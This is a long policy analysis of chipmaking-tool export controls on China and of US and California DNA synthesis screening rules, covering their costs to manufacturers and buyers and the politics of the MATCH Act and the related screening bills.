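To control only the machines that would make dangerous chips, rule makers would have to know what each machine will print. Three problems make this difficult to know.

Patel and colleagues consider ASML's NXT:1980, one of the older immersion models, capable of making 7 nm chips, and probably finer ones if the buyer or a government will bear the cost of low speed and yield. A plant can buy it to make mature chips and later use it for advanced ones. Hua Hong, China's second-largest foundry, has so far made mostly mature chips but can reportedly now make 7 nm ones. heise online's *China's #2 chipmaker reportedly starts 7nm production* mentions several thousand wafers a month by the end of 2026.

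Output is also hard to verify. Estimates of China's advanced chip capacity differ threefold even among specialists who study the industry full-time, so an export official is unlikely to know what one production line will make in two years. McGuire describes SMIC plants in Beijing, Shanghai and Tianjin that the company presents as 28 nm projects, although he believes they are working on much finer processes. He doesn't give his evidence in the testimony, but a licence for those plants would depend on whether the official believed him or SMIC.

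Finally, a machine sold to one plant can be moved to another. According to McGuire, some plants linked to Huawei are across the street from plants on the Entity List. If officials allow sales to the unlisted plant, they have to trust that the machine, its spare parts and the engineers who run it will stay there.

### Thresholds, named factories and whole countries

Before 2022, American officials mostly targeted individual companies, including SMIC in 2020, while the Dutch government kept EUV machines out of China altogether. In September 2022, Jake Sullivan, then the national security adviser, announced that the United States would seek as large a lead as possible in key technologies, rather than try to stay a couple of generations ahead.

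In October 2022, the Bureau of Industry and Security restricted, throughout China, a list of tools essential for making advanced chips. It also restricted almost all American tools, including basic ones, for any Chinese plant that made advanced chips. The rules defined these as logic chips of 14 or 16 nm and below, DRAM of 18 nm and below, and flash memory with many layers. McGuire notes that the government could have tried to ban every chipmaking tool containing American technology, which would have covered practically all tools made anywhere, but it chose a more targeted approach.

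This limited the burden on mature plants, which could still buy tools that were not on the national list. But an exporter had to know what a plant made, and the operator of a plant near the threshold had a reason to describe it as mature.

The Dutch and Japanese controls that followed in 2023 depend more on what the machine can do. The Dutch controls, for example, use a measure of how accurately a machine lays one layer over another. An inspector can check this before the machine leaves the factory, without asking the buyer anything. But the same accuracy also helps plants that make car chips, and the licence requirement applies to them too.

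In December 2024 the Bureau of Industry and Security applied its strictest rules for foreign-made tools to sixteen named plants that it believed made advanced chips. It also restricted deep ultraviolet lithography and other tools that can be used to make both mature and advanced chips, but only for certain Chinese plants.

A list of names restricts sales only to the plants on it, so in principle it is the most precise of the three approaches. But it goes out of date whenever a company builds a new plant or sets up a subsidiary. McGuire counts Huawei, SMIC and the flash-memory maker YMTC among the listed companies with unlisted affiliates. Allied governments also let their companies sell less advanced tools to the plants on the American list.

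### Foreign-owned plants in China

The country-wide rules covered some plants owned by companies from allied countries. The South Korean memory makers Samsung and SK Hynix run some of their biggest plants in China. In October 2022 the Bureau of Industry and Security gave both companies, and TSMC for its Nanjing plant, permission to keep importing tools for a year. In 2023 it made the Korean companies' permission open-ended by naming their Chinese plants "validated end-users", which could receive listed tools without a separate licence for each shipment.

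In August 2025 the bureau announced that it would withdraw this status at the end of the year. It planned to license what the plants needed to keep running, but not tools to expand or upgrade them. It then moved Samsung and SK Hynix to yearly approvals for 2026.

These authorisations sort users by owner instead of by machine or product. A Korean memory company has a strong reason not to pass tools to a Chinese rival, and its own government can investigate it. Officials can therefore allow a large amount of harmless production without monitoring every wafer. SecureDNA's exemption tokens also give known users advance approval, but only for particular sequences, whereas an authorisation covers the tools of an entire plant.

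Basing approvals on ownership does not help a Chinese company that makes only washing-machine chips. It also does little to address the fear that Chinese engineers will learn skills in a foreign-owned plant and use them elsewhere. A yearly approval protects a plant less than an open-ended one, because plants plan their equipment several years ahead.

### Should the controls go further?

Fedasiuk and Torres argue that officials should judge a machine by what it can make, regardless of what the buyer declares. They propose thresholds for measurable properties such as wavelength, aperture and accuracy. American officials would by default refuse exports of machines above the thresholds to all of China and other countries of concern, and would press allies to do the same. Officials would not have to prove what a buyer intends, and buying through an unlisted subsidiary would no longer give an advantage.

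They expect many deep ultraviolet machines to remain available, because the thresholds would restrict only those suited to advanced production. Whether this holds depends on where officials set the thresholds. The NXT:1980 is one of the main machines that Chinese plants use for mature chips, so if it can also make 7 nm chips, a threshold strict enough to restrict it would affect mature production too.

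McGuire wants a broader rule that would restrict every tool able to process 300 mm wafers. Advanced plants use only that size, so the rule would cover all of them, along with most plants that make chips of 90 nm and below. The rule is aimed at accelerators, which use about 1% of SMIC's silicon. But it would restrict new tools for SMIC's 300 mm production, which brought in 78.9% of its wafer revenue in the third quarter of 2026, according to 聯合新聞網's *中芯好猛Q3獲利增1.2倍 三項業務爆發推升*.

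McGuire sees this as partly the purpose of the controls. He cites a projection that China's share of the world's mature chips will rise from 34% in 2023 to 47% in 2027, and fears that China could then cut off supplies to other countries. On that view, a new Chinese plant that makes car chips adds to the danger.

People who worry mainly about AI or weapons have much less reason to accept the burden. Hsiao (2026), in *China's foundries have won the mature-node argument, not the self-sufficiency one*, reports that Chinese mature-node plants are running at full capacity, largely for Chinese customers, while the gap in lithography and at the leading edge remains. Refusing these plants another machine means fewer chips for cars and appliances but does not reduce existing advanced production. China already has several hundred immersion machines, and a few of them could print all of Huawei's accelerators.

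That objection is strong against limits on new sales but weaker against limits on servicing, which would affect machines already in China. Fedasiuk and Torres say that immersion machines need specialised maintenance about every six months, often from ASML's own staff. They and McGuire want to restrict this maintenance, and the MATCH Act would do so. If Chinese engineers could not take over the work, advanced production would probably decline.

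The burden on legitimate users would depend on which plants lost servicing for their machines. McGuire's main proposal covers advanced plants, where at least some of the machines print accelerators. Fedasiuk and Torres would limit servicing for every machine above their technical thresholds, whoever owns it. Under their proposal, a plant that had made only car chips for ten years could lose the use of machines it had bought legally, whereas a sales ban would only stop it from buying more.

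## What chip-tool controls have cost manufacturers and chip buyers

American companies lost revenue, market value and bank credit when the US government put their Chinese customers on a restricted list, and didn't find new customers to make up for the losses. The biggest chip-tool makers fared better. Their sales to China kept growing for years after the controls began, and ASML's sales there have fallen only moderately from a very high peak. Huawei almost certainly pays more for its processors, but there is little sign so far that lithography controls have caused chip shortages outside China.

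### Suppliers whose customers went on a list

The most careful estimate of what export controls cost exporters comes from *Securing Technological Leadership* (2024, revised 2025), a Federal Reserve Bank of New York staff study by Crosignani, Han and colleagues. They collected by hand the Chinese names on three US government lists: the Entity List, a list of military end users, and a list of buyers whose legitimacy officials could not verify. They then used a commercial database of business relationships to identify the American firms that had been selling to those buyers.

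The researchers followed these suppliers from three years before a customer was listed to three years after. They compared each one with similar-sized firms in the same industry that exported to China, but not to a listed customer. A tariff or an industry slump should affect both groups, so a gap that opens after the listing is probably due to the export control.

| Outcome for affected suppliers | Change |
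|---|---|
| Share price over the next 20 days, allowing for market movements | −2.5% |
| Revenue | −8.6% |
| Operating profit | Down by a quarter of its average |
| Employees | −6.6% |
| Investment in plant and equipment | No significant change |
| Bank credit | Smaller term loans, higher interest, shorter maturities |

The fall in share price cost the average supplier $857 million in market value. Multiplied by 156 suppliers, this gives the study's best-known figure, a loss of $130 billion. Share prices reflect the profits that investors expect over many years, so the $130 billion is not an annual loss. It also already includes the lost revenue that investors foresaw, so adding the two would count the same loss twice. The average depends heavily on a few very large companies. A 2.5% fall that costs $857 million implies a company worth about $34 billion.

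Suppliers did not replace the customers they lost. In the three years after a listing, their total number of customers fell, their number of American customers hardly changed, and they gained no significant share of customers in Europe or allied Asian countries.

Affected suppliers also stopped selling to some Chinese firms that were not on any list. They ended 50% to 75% more relationships with unlisted Chinese customers than comparable firms did, and began 60% to 68% fewer new ones with Chinese customers. Crosignani and colleagues suggest that suppliers feared further controls, or that an unlisted buyer would pass the goods to a listed one. The average affected supplier ended only about one such relationship every two years. But these unlisted buyers are the legitimate users that a list of names is meant to spare, and records of licence refusals would not include them.

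The study has two weaknesses as evidence on lithography. First, its results describe export controls in general, because its sample includes American suppliers of every kind to listed Chinese firms, many of them in telecommunications and transport. Its share-price data also end in 2022, just as the broad controls on chip tools began. Second, its revenue and employment estimates could exaggerate the average loss, because the researchers kept only cases in which the customer's first listing was also the one that hurt the supplier's share price most. This removed 17 of 156 cases, though they report similar but less precise results without the restriction.

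Later commentary has not added an independent estimate of these costs. CSIS's *Collateral Damage* draws on the New York study and on interviews with industry experts. CEPA's *US-China Tech Controls Face Problematic Diagnosis* discusses the New York study alongside another on Chinese innovation, but the second study covers controls on dual-use technology from 2007 to 2019, before the main restrictions on chip tools.

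### Toolmakers sold more to China, but shipped less from America

CSIS's *The True Impact of Allied Export Controls*, by Gregory Allen, looks at chip tools separately. It uses revenue from China as reported in the accounts of the six largest toolmakers: Applied Materials, Lam Research and KLA in the United States, Tokyo Electron and Advantest in Japan, and ASML. For the three American companies, revenue from China grew faster than revenue from the rest of the world in every year from 2016 to 2024 (the 2024 figure is an estimate). ASML and the Japanese companies also did better in China than elsewhere.

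This can be consistent with the New York study because the two measure different things. Crosignani and colleagues estimated how far a supplier fell behind similar companies, which can happen while its sales are rising. Allen had no comparison group and reported only whether sales rose. Unlike many suppliers, the toolmakers could also still sell less advanced tools to the rest of China's chip industry, which was expanding very fast.

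Allen argues that the controls changed who bought which tools but didn't reduce demand much. If a Chinese plant can't buy an advanced machine, customers still want the chips it would have made, so a plant in Taiwan or South Korea buys the machine instead. He quotes Roger Dassen, ASML's chief financial officer, who told analysts in July 2024 that the company models its sales on global demand for wafers and that the country where they are made "doesn't matter". The argument works best for a company without close rivals, such as ASML in EUV machines. A toolmaker with strong competitors might lose the Chinese sale and then lose the Taiwanese one to a rival.

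In Allen's data, the clearest loss is to American factories. He divided the three American companies' equipment sales to China by all US exports of such equipment to China. In 2016 the ratio was 1.1, so nearly everything they sold there could have been shipped from the United States. By 2024 it was 3.1, so at most about a third could have been. Industry sources told CSIS that much of the shift began as a legal way to avoid rules that covered only goods shipped from the United States. KLA and Applied Materials have since committed to expanding in Singapore, and Lam has built its largest plant in Malaysia. Shareholders may have lost little from the shift, but American workers lost production work that might otherwise have stayed in the country.

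Allen supports strong controls and wants to make it as expensive as possible for China to replace foreign tools. RAND funded the paper. Readers can check his revenue figures, which come from company accounts, but his claim about what would have happened without controls is much harder to test.

### ASML's sales to China

ASML reports each country's share of its system sales, which exclude servicing and upgrades. These shares swing widely from one quarter to the next. China's share fell from 47% in the third quarter of 2024 (ICT Business, *ASML Expects Significant Sales Drop in China*, 2025) to 27% in the second quarter of 2025 (SpaceDaily, 2025), then rose to 42% in the third quarter (ICT Business, 2025).

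The table converts some of the shares into approximate euros. The annual shares come from Zacks' *ASML's Revenue Mix is Changing*, and the annual sales come from ASML's *Annual Report 2025*. The share for the fourth quarter of 2025 comes from TrendForce, and the share for the third quarter of 2026 comes from Tom's Hardware's *ASML reports record $13 billion quarter, vows to expand capacity* (2026).

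| Period | China's share of system sales | Approximate value |
|---|---|---|
| 2024 | 41% | €8.9 billion |
| 2025 | 33% | €8.1 billion |
| 2026, forecast | About 20% | €6.5 billion |
| Third quarter of 2025 | 42% | €2.3 billion |
| Fourth quarter of 2025 | 36% | €2.7 billion |
| Third quarter of 2026 | 23% | €1.9 billion |

The 20% forecast is Dassen's, according to Asianet Newsable's *ASML CEO Says China Competition Risk Is ‘Pretty Low’* (2026). The €6.5 billion figure is based on the assumption that ASML meets its revenue forecast for the year and earns as much from servicing and upgrades in the fourth quarter as in the third.

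Between the third quarters of 2025 and 2026, China's share fell by almost half, but the value of its purchases fell by only about 17%. Most of the drop in share came from other customers buying more. If Chinese plants had spent as much in 2026 as in 2025, their share would still have dropped from 33% to about 24%.

ASML has also tended to expect a bigger decline in its China sales than it got. In July 2025 it forecast that China would provide around 25% of that year's revenue, according to Caixin Global's *ASML Expects China Revenue Drop Following Backlog-Fueled Surge* (2026), but China's final share of system sales was 33%. In January 2026 it forecast a share of about 20% for that year. It kept that forecast in October, but by then it had raised its expected total revenue by about a fifth, so it was expecting considerably more revenue from China.

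### Why the fall doesn't measure the cost

Chinese buying rose before the rules tightened, partly because buyers expected the change. Allen thinks Chinese chipmakers bought machines early, and he cites a July 2024 remark by ASML's chief executive that the chipmakers were struggling to "digest" their purchases. Many tools were probably still waiting for installation. Caixin Global's headline points to another cause, a backlog of earlier orders that ASML was working through. But Parameter's *ASML Stock Surges on Earnings Beat While China Concerns Emerge* reports that Dassen, an ASML executive, dismissed concerns about stockpiling in October 2025.

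Suppose Chinese plants would have bought 50 machines a year for four years without controls. Fearing a ban, they instead buy 70 in each of the first two years and 30 in each of the next two. Annual sales fall by 40, but the total is still 200, so the toolmaker has lost nothing except perhaps the cost of an uneven production schedule. If the plants bought only 20 in each of the last two years, the total would be 180, a loss of 20 machines, though comparing only the best year with the worst would suggest a loss of 50.

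The toolmaker's lost profit therefore has to be added up over the whole period:

cost = (sales to China without controls − actual sales to China) × profit margin − extra profit from machines resold elsewhere

Nobody can observe what a company would have sold without the controls, and this is especially hard to estimate for EUV. ASML's EUV sales to China were zero both before and after the recent controls, so its accounts show no fall, although this may be its largest loss. In the third quarter of 2026, the company earned €4.1 billion from 17 EUV machines, or about €240 million each. If Chinese plants would have bought ten a year, ASML is losing about €2.4 billion in annual sales, minus whatever it sold to other customers instead.

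Judging roughly by the types of machine ASML sold in 2025, that year's fall fits a pause after heavy buying better than a wave of refusals under the Dutch licence rule. Sales of immersion machines, which need a licence, rose by about €0.6 billion across all countries, while sales of older types without immersion fell by about €1.4 billion. If the rule had caused the fall, immersion sales should have dropped and sales of the older types held up. ASML also reported that its deep ultraviolet business in China was stronger than it had expected and that demand for mainstream machines elsewhere was weak. The sales figures aren't broken down by country, so they can't rule out lost immersion sales in China.

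### Has AI demand made up for the loss?

Defenders of the controls can point out that ASML has had its best years under them. Total sales rose 15.6% to €32.7 billion in 2025, and net income rose from €7.6 billion to €9.6 billion. The company expects sales of €44 billion to €45 billion in 2026.

ASML's system sales to China fell by about €0.8 billion in 2025, while its sales to other countries rose by about €3.5 billion. In 2026, sales to China look likely to fall by about €1.5 billion and sales to other countries to rise by nearly €10 billion. EUV machines accounted for €3.3 billion of the growth in 2025, and ASML attributes much of the demand to AI.

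But plants in Taiwan and South Korea would probably have bought EUV machines for AI chips whether or not ASML could sell more to China. If so, their orders make the cost of the controls easier for ASML to bear but don't reduce it.

Growth elsewhere reduces the cost to ASML when demand exceeds its production capacity, as the company expects in 2027 and 2028. ASML could then sell a machine that it can't sell to a Chinese plant to the next customer in the queue, and would lose only the difference in price. This depends on the next customer wanting the same kind of machine, or on ASML being able to move workers and parts from one model to another, since a plant waiting for an EUV machine has little use for an older immersion machine.

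ASML's accounts are also evidence against the fear that lost Chinese sales will leave too little money for research. The company increased its research spending by 9.2% in 2025, to €4.7 billion, and returned €8.5 billion to shareholders. A company in that position can lose €1 billion of sales without cutting a research programme. A smaller toolmaker that sells mostly older equipment and gets little from the AI boom may not be able to. The New York study found that affected suppliers cut staff but not investment, which suggests that even companies with real losses protected their long-term plans first.

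### What Huawei and other Chinese firms pay

Among Chinese device makers, Huawei bears most of the cost of the EUV ban, because SMIC has to make Huawei's processors with repeated exposures on immersion machines. Neither company publishes that cost, but the method from the last section can be used to estimate roughly how it varies with chip size.

If 80% of 600 mm² accelerator dies work at a plant with EUV machines and 40% work at a plant without them, the second plant needs twice as many wafers to make the same number of accelerators. If defects are spread evenly, about 96% of 100 mm² phone processors work at the first plant and 86% at the second, so the second plant needs only 12% more wafers to make the same number of phone processors. If the extra exposures needed without EUV also add 30% to the cost of each wafer, a phone processor costs about 46% more to make at the second plant, and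 an accelerator costs 160% more.

On these assumptions, the ban raises the cost of AI accelerators by a larger percentage than the cost of phone chips, which is what a government worried about AI would want. But a price comparison leaves out that the phone buyer also gets a processor that is slower and drains the battery faster than one made with TSMC's latest process.

Plants that make only mature chips bear other costs. If a plant borrows at 5% to buy a €50 million machine early, each year the machine sits in its crate costs €2.5 million in interest. Industry sources told CSIS that some Chinese customers now require toolmakers to remove all US citizens from their supply chains and to ship from outside the United States. This must slow purchasing and narrow the choice of suppliers, but nobody has published an estimate of the cost.

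The firms on the American lists seem to have adapted faster than their suppliers. Crosignani and colleagues found that the number of suppliers to a listed Chinese firm did not change significantly, because the firm replaced American suppliers with Chinese ones. It also bought more from its existing suppliers in other countries. The researchers cite the example of ASML, whose machines Chinese firms bought for years before the Dutch government restricted them. Some toolmakers therefore lost money under the same American rule that brought others extra sales.

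### Memory prices outside China

Electronics makers worldwide faced a memory shortage in 2026. TrendForce reported that analysts expected Samsung, SK Hynix and others to expand over the following one to two years. ASML expects its sales of equipment to memory makers to grow by about 75% in 2026, which suggests that the shortage is mostly due to AI demand exceeding plant capacity.

Export controls could still have made it worse, because the American government has been unwilling to license tools for expanding Samsung's and SK Hynix's plants in China. The companies can build elsewhere, but a new plant takes years. But the controls have evidently not stopped China's own memory makers from expanding, since Dassen named memory as one source of the strong Chinese demand for ASML's machines. Finding the effect on prices would require estimating how much memory the Chinese plants would have added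 without the restrictions.

### Nexperia and the missing car chips

The closest observed case of a sudden interruption in the supply of mature chips involved Nexperia, a Dutch company owned by the Chinese firm Wingtech, and was unrelated to lithography. Nexperia makes simple parts such as diodes and transistors, which carmakers use in very large numbers. At the end of September 2025, the Dutch government feared that Wingtech would move technology and production out of Europe, so it invoked an emergency law that let it block decisions by Nexperia's management. Within days China barred exports from Nexperia's Chinese operations, which packaged most of the company's chips.

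Carmakers soon ran short of chips. Honda stopped production at a plant in Mexico and reduced it in the United States and Canada. China began to allow some exports again in November, and the Dutch government suspended its order later that month. The dispute between Nexperia's Dutch and Chinese operations continued.

The shortage arose because finished parts could not leave China. The plants could make the chips throughout, and no government had refused anyone a lithography machine. American export controls were part of the background, since Wingtech was already on the Entity List and, just before the Dutch order, the United States had extended the list's restrictions to companies at least half owned by a listed firm.

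The case still shows how much damage a missing cheap chip can do. Suppose a carmaker earns $2,000 on each car and can't finish one for lack of a 10-cent transistor. Its loss is 20,000 times the price of the part. Carmakers can't quickly switch parts, because they have to test a replacement before using it in a vehicle. Crosignani and colleagues cite research on the 2011 earthquake in Japan, which found that manufacturers could barely substitute one input for another in the short run.

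A ban on selling lithography machines would affect chip buyers much more slowly than the Nexperia case did. Existing plants would keep producing, and those with machines in storage could expand for a while. Buyers would have years to find other suppliers, whereas Nexperia's customers had weeks. A ban on servicing the machines would be closer to the Nexperia case, because it could take working machines out of production.

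### What a wider ban could cost

The losses above have already happened or are in ASML's forecast under existing rules. A ban on selling any deep ultraviolet machine to China would put ASML's remaining system sales there at risk. These are worth about €6.5 billion a year, or about 15% of the company's expected 2026 revenue. If half of that is gross profit, ASML would lose at most about €3.3 billion a year on machines, or about €1.6 billion if it could sell half of them elsewhere at the same price. It would also lose servicing income if the ban covered servicing. A ban on immersion machines alone would cost ASML less.

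A ban might cost the company more future sales than its current forecasts suggest. It has underestimated Chinese purchases two years in a row, and Dassen expects Chinese demand to remain very strong in 2027 and beyond, as new plants open for mainstream logic chips and memory.

For chip buyers, the effect on prices can be estimated roughly:

percentage price rise ≈ percentage of supply lost ÷ combined responsiveness

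Responsiveness here is the percentage by which buyers cut purchases, plus the percentage by which other plants increase production, when prices rise by 1%. Suppose a ban leaves the world with 3% fewer mature chips than it would otherwise have had. In the first year, when buyers can't redesign their products and other plants are at capacity, responsiveness might be 0.3, and prices would rise by about 10%. After several years of new construction, responsiveness might be 1.5, and the price increase would shrink to 2%.

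The 3% is only an assumption, and the true figure depends mainly on whether the ban covers servicing. If it covers only new sales, China's existing machines and its stock of uninstalled ones would reduce the loss, and much of the lost supply would be capacity that nobody had built yet. If engineers had to stop maintaining several hundred immersion machines, production could fall within months, before plants elsewhere could respond. Carmakers and appliance makers would then face a shortage much more like the Nexperia one, but across many more types of chip.

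## How the burden has affected political support

A light burden has not been enough to win lasting political support. DNA screening, which burdens users less, stayed voluntary in the United States for years, while the more burdensome lithography controls grew from one blocked sale into licensing rules in several countries. Complaints about cost have changed details of both controls but seem to have had little effect on whether either survived.

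### Screening before 2024

In 2002, scientists made poliovirus by chemical synthesis, which showed that custom DNA could be dangerous. *The Evolution of the United States Nucleic Acid Screening Policies* (Epstein, Williams and Sharkey, 2026) describes what followed as a series of reactive steps by private groups and the government. DNA companies had screening software by the mid-2000s, and in 2009 several of them founded the International Gene Synthesis Consortium to check orders and customers using a common protocol. In 2010, the US Department of Health and Human Services issued voluntary guidance that asked for much of what the consortium's members already did.

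The guidance then went 13 years without an update. Two senators complained about this in July 2023 in a summary of their bill, *Gene Synthesis Safety and Security Act* (Office of Senator Hickenlooper, 2023). A House bill from the same month would have made screening compulsory, but *Securing Gene Synthesis Act* (The Lobby News) lists only two cosponsors, both Democrats, and the bill never became law. Members of both parties backed a milder request, which asked the Biden White House for strong guidance that would also promote innovation (Office of Congresswoman Julia Brownley, *Brownley Leads Bipartisan Bicameral Effort to Establish Biosecurity Guardrails in DNA Research*).

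Indifference probably did more to prevent a screening mandate in these years than organised opposition. The leading DNA companies already screened orders, so they had little to lose from a law, and most biologists would hardly have noticed one.

### The 2024 framework and its late replacement

In April 2024 the Biden administration's framework made screening a condition of federal research money (ASPR, *2024 OSTP Framework for Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening*). On 5 May 2025, President Trump ordered agencies to revise or replace the framework within 90 days.

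The order didn't explicitly cancel the framework, so researchers and suppliers couldn't be sure whether it still applied. The framework's status was still unclear in March 2026, according to the California Assembly Committee on Health's *AB 1864* (2026), an analysis of a state screening bill. Pennsylvania State University's website described the framework as paused. The White House issued the replacement, NSTM-6, in November 2026, 15 months after the deadline.

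The burden on researchers is a poor explanation for the framework's withdrawal. If the administration had found the framework too burdensome, it would presumably have written a lighter one, but NSTM-6 is stricter. ChinaTalk's *How the US and China Can Cooperate on AI Biorisk* reports that the administration promised something bigger and more enforceable, and that biosecurity then largely dropped off its agenda. In *Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening elements of EO 14292* (2025), the research consortium EBRC suggested ways to assess screening and asked for regular updates to the standards, but did not ask for repeal.

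The framework was an executive policy, so a new administration could withdraw it without Congress's approval, however light its burden on users. The Nuclear Threat Initiative points out that NSTM-6 has the same weakness.

### The open letter and the bills in Congress

While the framework's status was unresolved, life scientists, technologists, national security experts and former White House officials asked Congress for a law requiring every manufacturer of synthetic DNA to screen orders and keep records (GEN's *Open Letter*, published on 3 June 2026). The heads of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Microsoft AI also signed, according to The Decoder's *AI can now coach amateur virologists*. The signatories argued that AI could erode the knowledge barriers that have kept biological weapons out of reach, and that screening is one of the most effective and least restrictive defences.

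The light burden was therefore part of the case for a mandate. But the AI executives who recommended it would carry little of that burden, which, as ChinaTalk notes, falls mainly on DNA companies. Signatures from those companies are better evidence that the burden is acceptable. FAI's *In Support of Mandatory Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening and Recordkeeping* (2026) reports that leaders of American DNA manufacturers also signed the letter, which FAI, a think tank, helped organise.

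The letter's effect is unclear. Three weeks later, Senator Jon Ossoff cited it in a letter to the White House science office (Office of Senator Ossoff, 2026). The White House issued NSTM-6 in November, but that policy had been due since the previous year.

Congress has not passed a mandate for DNA synthesis screening. The main Senate bill, S. 3741, dates from January 2026. According to Mondaq, the Commerce Department would require DNA companies to screen orders and customers, NIST would set up a place to test biosecurity tools, and officials would look for ways to streamline existing oversight. The bill's Republican sponsor, Tom Cotton, presented it partly as relief from regulation. In Idaho Business Review's *US lawmakers introduce bill to screen sales of potentially dangerous synthetic DNA* (2026), he warned against letting outdated federal policies hold back American biotechnology.

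A bipartisan House bill, H.R. 10197, followed on 31 August and went to the Energy and Commerce Committee, according to PolicySoup's *H.R. 10197 (119th)*. In November the Nuclear Threat Initiative urged sponsors to merge the two bills and try to pass the result early in the next Congress, which begins in January 2027. Bills that haven't passed by then lapse, so the sponsors would have to reintroduce them.

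The House has been quicker to pass a bill that imposes no requirements. The House Science Committee's *H.R. 3029, the Nucleic Acid Standards for Biosecurity Act* describes the bill as strengthening biosecurity "without regulation". It would support voluntary standards and give NIST $5 million a year for the work. The bill reached the Senate on 21 July 2026, according to BillTrack50. Some legislators evidently still worry about the burden of a mandate. But the bill could also help a later mandate, because compulsory screening needs agreed standards.

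### California's mandate

On its third attempt, California got further than Congress. Its first bill died in committee in 2020, and Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the second in 2021. The California Senate Judiciary Committee's *AB 1864* (2026) quotes his reasons. He objected that the state would charge companies fees before the programme existed, and he doubted that a patchwork of state and federal rules suited an international problem.

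Newsom signed the new bill, AB 1864, on 30 September 2026, after a final Assembly vote of 77 to 0. Companies may not sell synthetic DNA or benchtop synthesizers in California unless they follow the 2024 federal framework and publicly declare that they do. The bill's backers, who included Anthropic and the California Medical Association, told legislators that the framework "imposes minimal burdens on legitimate research". The Senate committee received no opposition by its deadline.

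Legislators adjusted the bill for legitimate users. By May they had added a clause stating that the bill doesn't regulate customers, with drug research, clinical tests and gene therapy among the examples. The California Assembly's *AB 1864* (2026) records no opposition "to the current version", so someone may have objected to an earlier one. The final text, reproduced in GovBuddy's *AB 1864* (2026), also delays the parts of the framework that were due in October 2026, such as 50-letter screening, until October 2027.

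Still, legislators raised the maximum penalty from $1,000 to $5,000 a day, so a company that ignored the law for a year could owe about $1.8 million instead of $365,000. The state's justice department expects enforcement to cost taxpayers about $2.3 million a year.

An amendment to California's bill may add to the burden by fixing the standard at the September 2024 version of the federal rules. The original bill let the state health department adopt newer versions. The White House replaced the 2024 version five weeks after Newsom signed the law, so a company that sells to a federally funded laboratory in California will have to follow both standards unless legislators amend it. Newsom warned about this kind of patchwork in 2021. New York could add a third standard. Its Assembly passed a gene synthesis bill in March 2026 and sent it to the state Senate, according to PRIA's *Relates to the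 operation of gene synthesis providers*.

### Why some DNA companies want a mandate

Companies that already screen want their competitors to bear the same cost. Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026) reports that Emily Leproust, chief executive of Twist Bioscience, has said most DNA companies are good actors but some are not. It also reports that researchers testing the system got several American companies to ship fragments of regulated viruses to home addresses without asking any questions.

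Responsible companies also have their reputation to protect. The sponsors of AB 1864 argued that an incident could destroy public trust in the industry and provoke a backlash. One careless supplier could bring much harsher rules on every company, so a light mandate now helps protect the responsible ones.

Critics mostly object to the form of a mandate. Some fear that large companies would write rules that small rivals can't afford to follow, and others prefer voluntary standards or a single national rule. The scientists whom Hovde and colleagues interviewed complained most about not knowing what a company would flag. Governments can address most of these complaints and still require screening.

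The lack of organised resistance from researchers so far is weak evidence that none will come later. NSTM-6 is not yet in full effect, so no university has lost money under it. If a whole university lost its grants because of one researcher's careless purchase, universities and scientific societies, which under Olson's theory are already organised to lobby, would have a strong reason to do so.

### From one EUV machine to yearly expansion

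The lithography controls began with one blocked sale. IO+'s *ASML caught between US and China over MATCH Act* (2026) reports that in 2019, under heavy American pressure, the Dutch government stopped ASML from delivering its first EUV machine to China. *Strip the MATCH Act From the Defense Bill*, from the opinion newsletter Amuse on X, adds that the machine contained too little American technology for Washington to block the sale itself. Secretary of State Mike Pompeo raised the matter with the Dutch prime minister, and the licence lapsed. This cost ASML a sale but did not deprive any Chinese plant of a machine it was already using.

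Chinese plants then made advanced chips on immersion machines, and the American government widened its controls. According to ChinaTalk's *Will the MATCH Act Change Chip Controls?*, the Bureau of Industry and Security updated the controls every year from October 2022 to December 2024. American suppliers lost sales and market value throughout this period, but the updates continued.

The expansion paused under President Trump. ChinaTalk reports that for more than a year his administration made no substantive update to the controls on chips and chipmaking tools and considered loosening them. In 2025 the administration also suspended for a year a rule that extended restrictions to affiliates of listed Chinese firms. The suppliers' losses may have played some part, but trade diplomacy seems the more likely cause. CSIS's *New Momentum, Old Problems*, by Emily Benson and Lexi Linafelter, describes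 a White House trying to preserve an economic détente with China. The administration tightened its rules in November 2026, but on AI chips rather than chipmaking tools. Eastland's *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia, chip sales* describes the new rule as a first step toward keeping Chinese firms from using clusters of chips that could train advanced AI models.

### The MATCH Act

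Members of Congress who disliked the long pause introduced the MATCH Act in April 2026. Tom's Hardware's *Congress moves to strip the DoC of chip-export discretion* sets out its original terms:

- No company could export immersion lithography machines or cryogenic etching tools, which carve chips at very low temperatures, to any buyer in China.
- SMIC, Huawei, Hua Hong, CXMT and YMTC, with all their affiliates, would face a presumption of refusal for tools, spare parts and servicing.
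- Allied governments would have 150 days to adopt equivalent controls. If they didn't, the United States would apply its own rules to their companies' tools.

Supporters quoted in Broadband Breakfast's *Bipartisan Bill Targets China’s Access to U.S. Semiconductor Technology* (2026) say that listing whole companies would stop them from moving equipment from older plants to advanced ones. But a listed company's plants for mature chips would also lose access.

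The MATCH Act has had strong support from both parties. Its Senate sponsors include the Democratic leader, Chuck Schumer, and several senior Republicans, and the House Foreign Affairs Committee approved it by 36 votes to 8. Supporters talk mostly about China's military and its progress in AI, but also about fair competition, since American toolmakers may not service advanced Chinese plants while ASML and Tokyo Electron still can. The act would extend that burden to foreign toolmakers, much as a screening mandate would extend the burden of screening to careless DNA companies.

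Amendments have narrowed the bill twice. An early amendment dropped the cryogenic etching tools. A later one replaced the ban on servicing machines already in China with a requirement for American permission, according to Eastland. This could spare plants that depend on regular maintenance, but only if officials grant permission. *Netherlands Seeks To Block US Bill Restricting China's Access To Chipmaking Tools* (Zhang, 2026) describes a Senate version that also required licences for servicing but directed officials to refuse them. If the final text keeps that policy of refusal, the change will make little practical difference.

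In early December 2026, the chairman of the Senate Banking Committee gave the last approval needed to attach the MATCH Act to the annual defence bill, according to Eastland's unnamed sources. Congress has passed a defence bill every year for half a century, so the MATCH Act will probably become law, although the White House could still ask for changes.

### Dutch and Japanese resistance

Dutch officials were lobbying hard in Washington by August 2026, according to TrendForce's *U.S. May Push Near-Total ASML China Ban on DUV Sales and Servicing* (2026). In November the Dutch foreign minister, Tom Berendsen, told reporters in Beijing that his government wanted to make sure the bill would not pass. The prime minister, Rob Jetten, planned to raise the bill with Trump at the G20 summit in December, and the European Union also objected.

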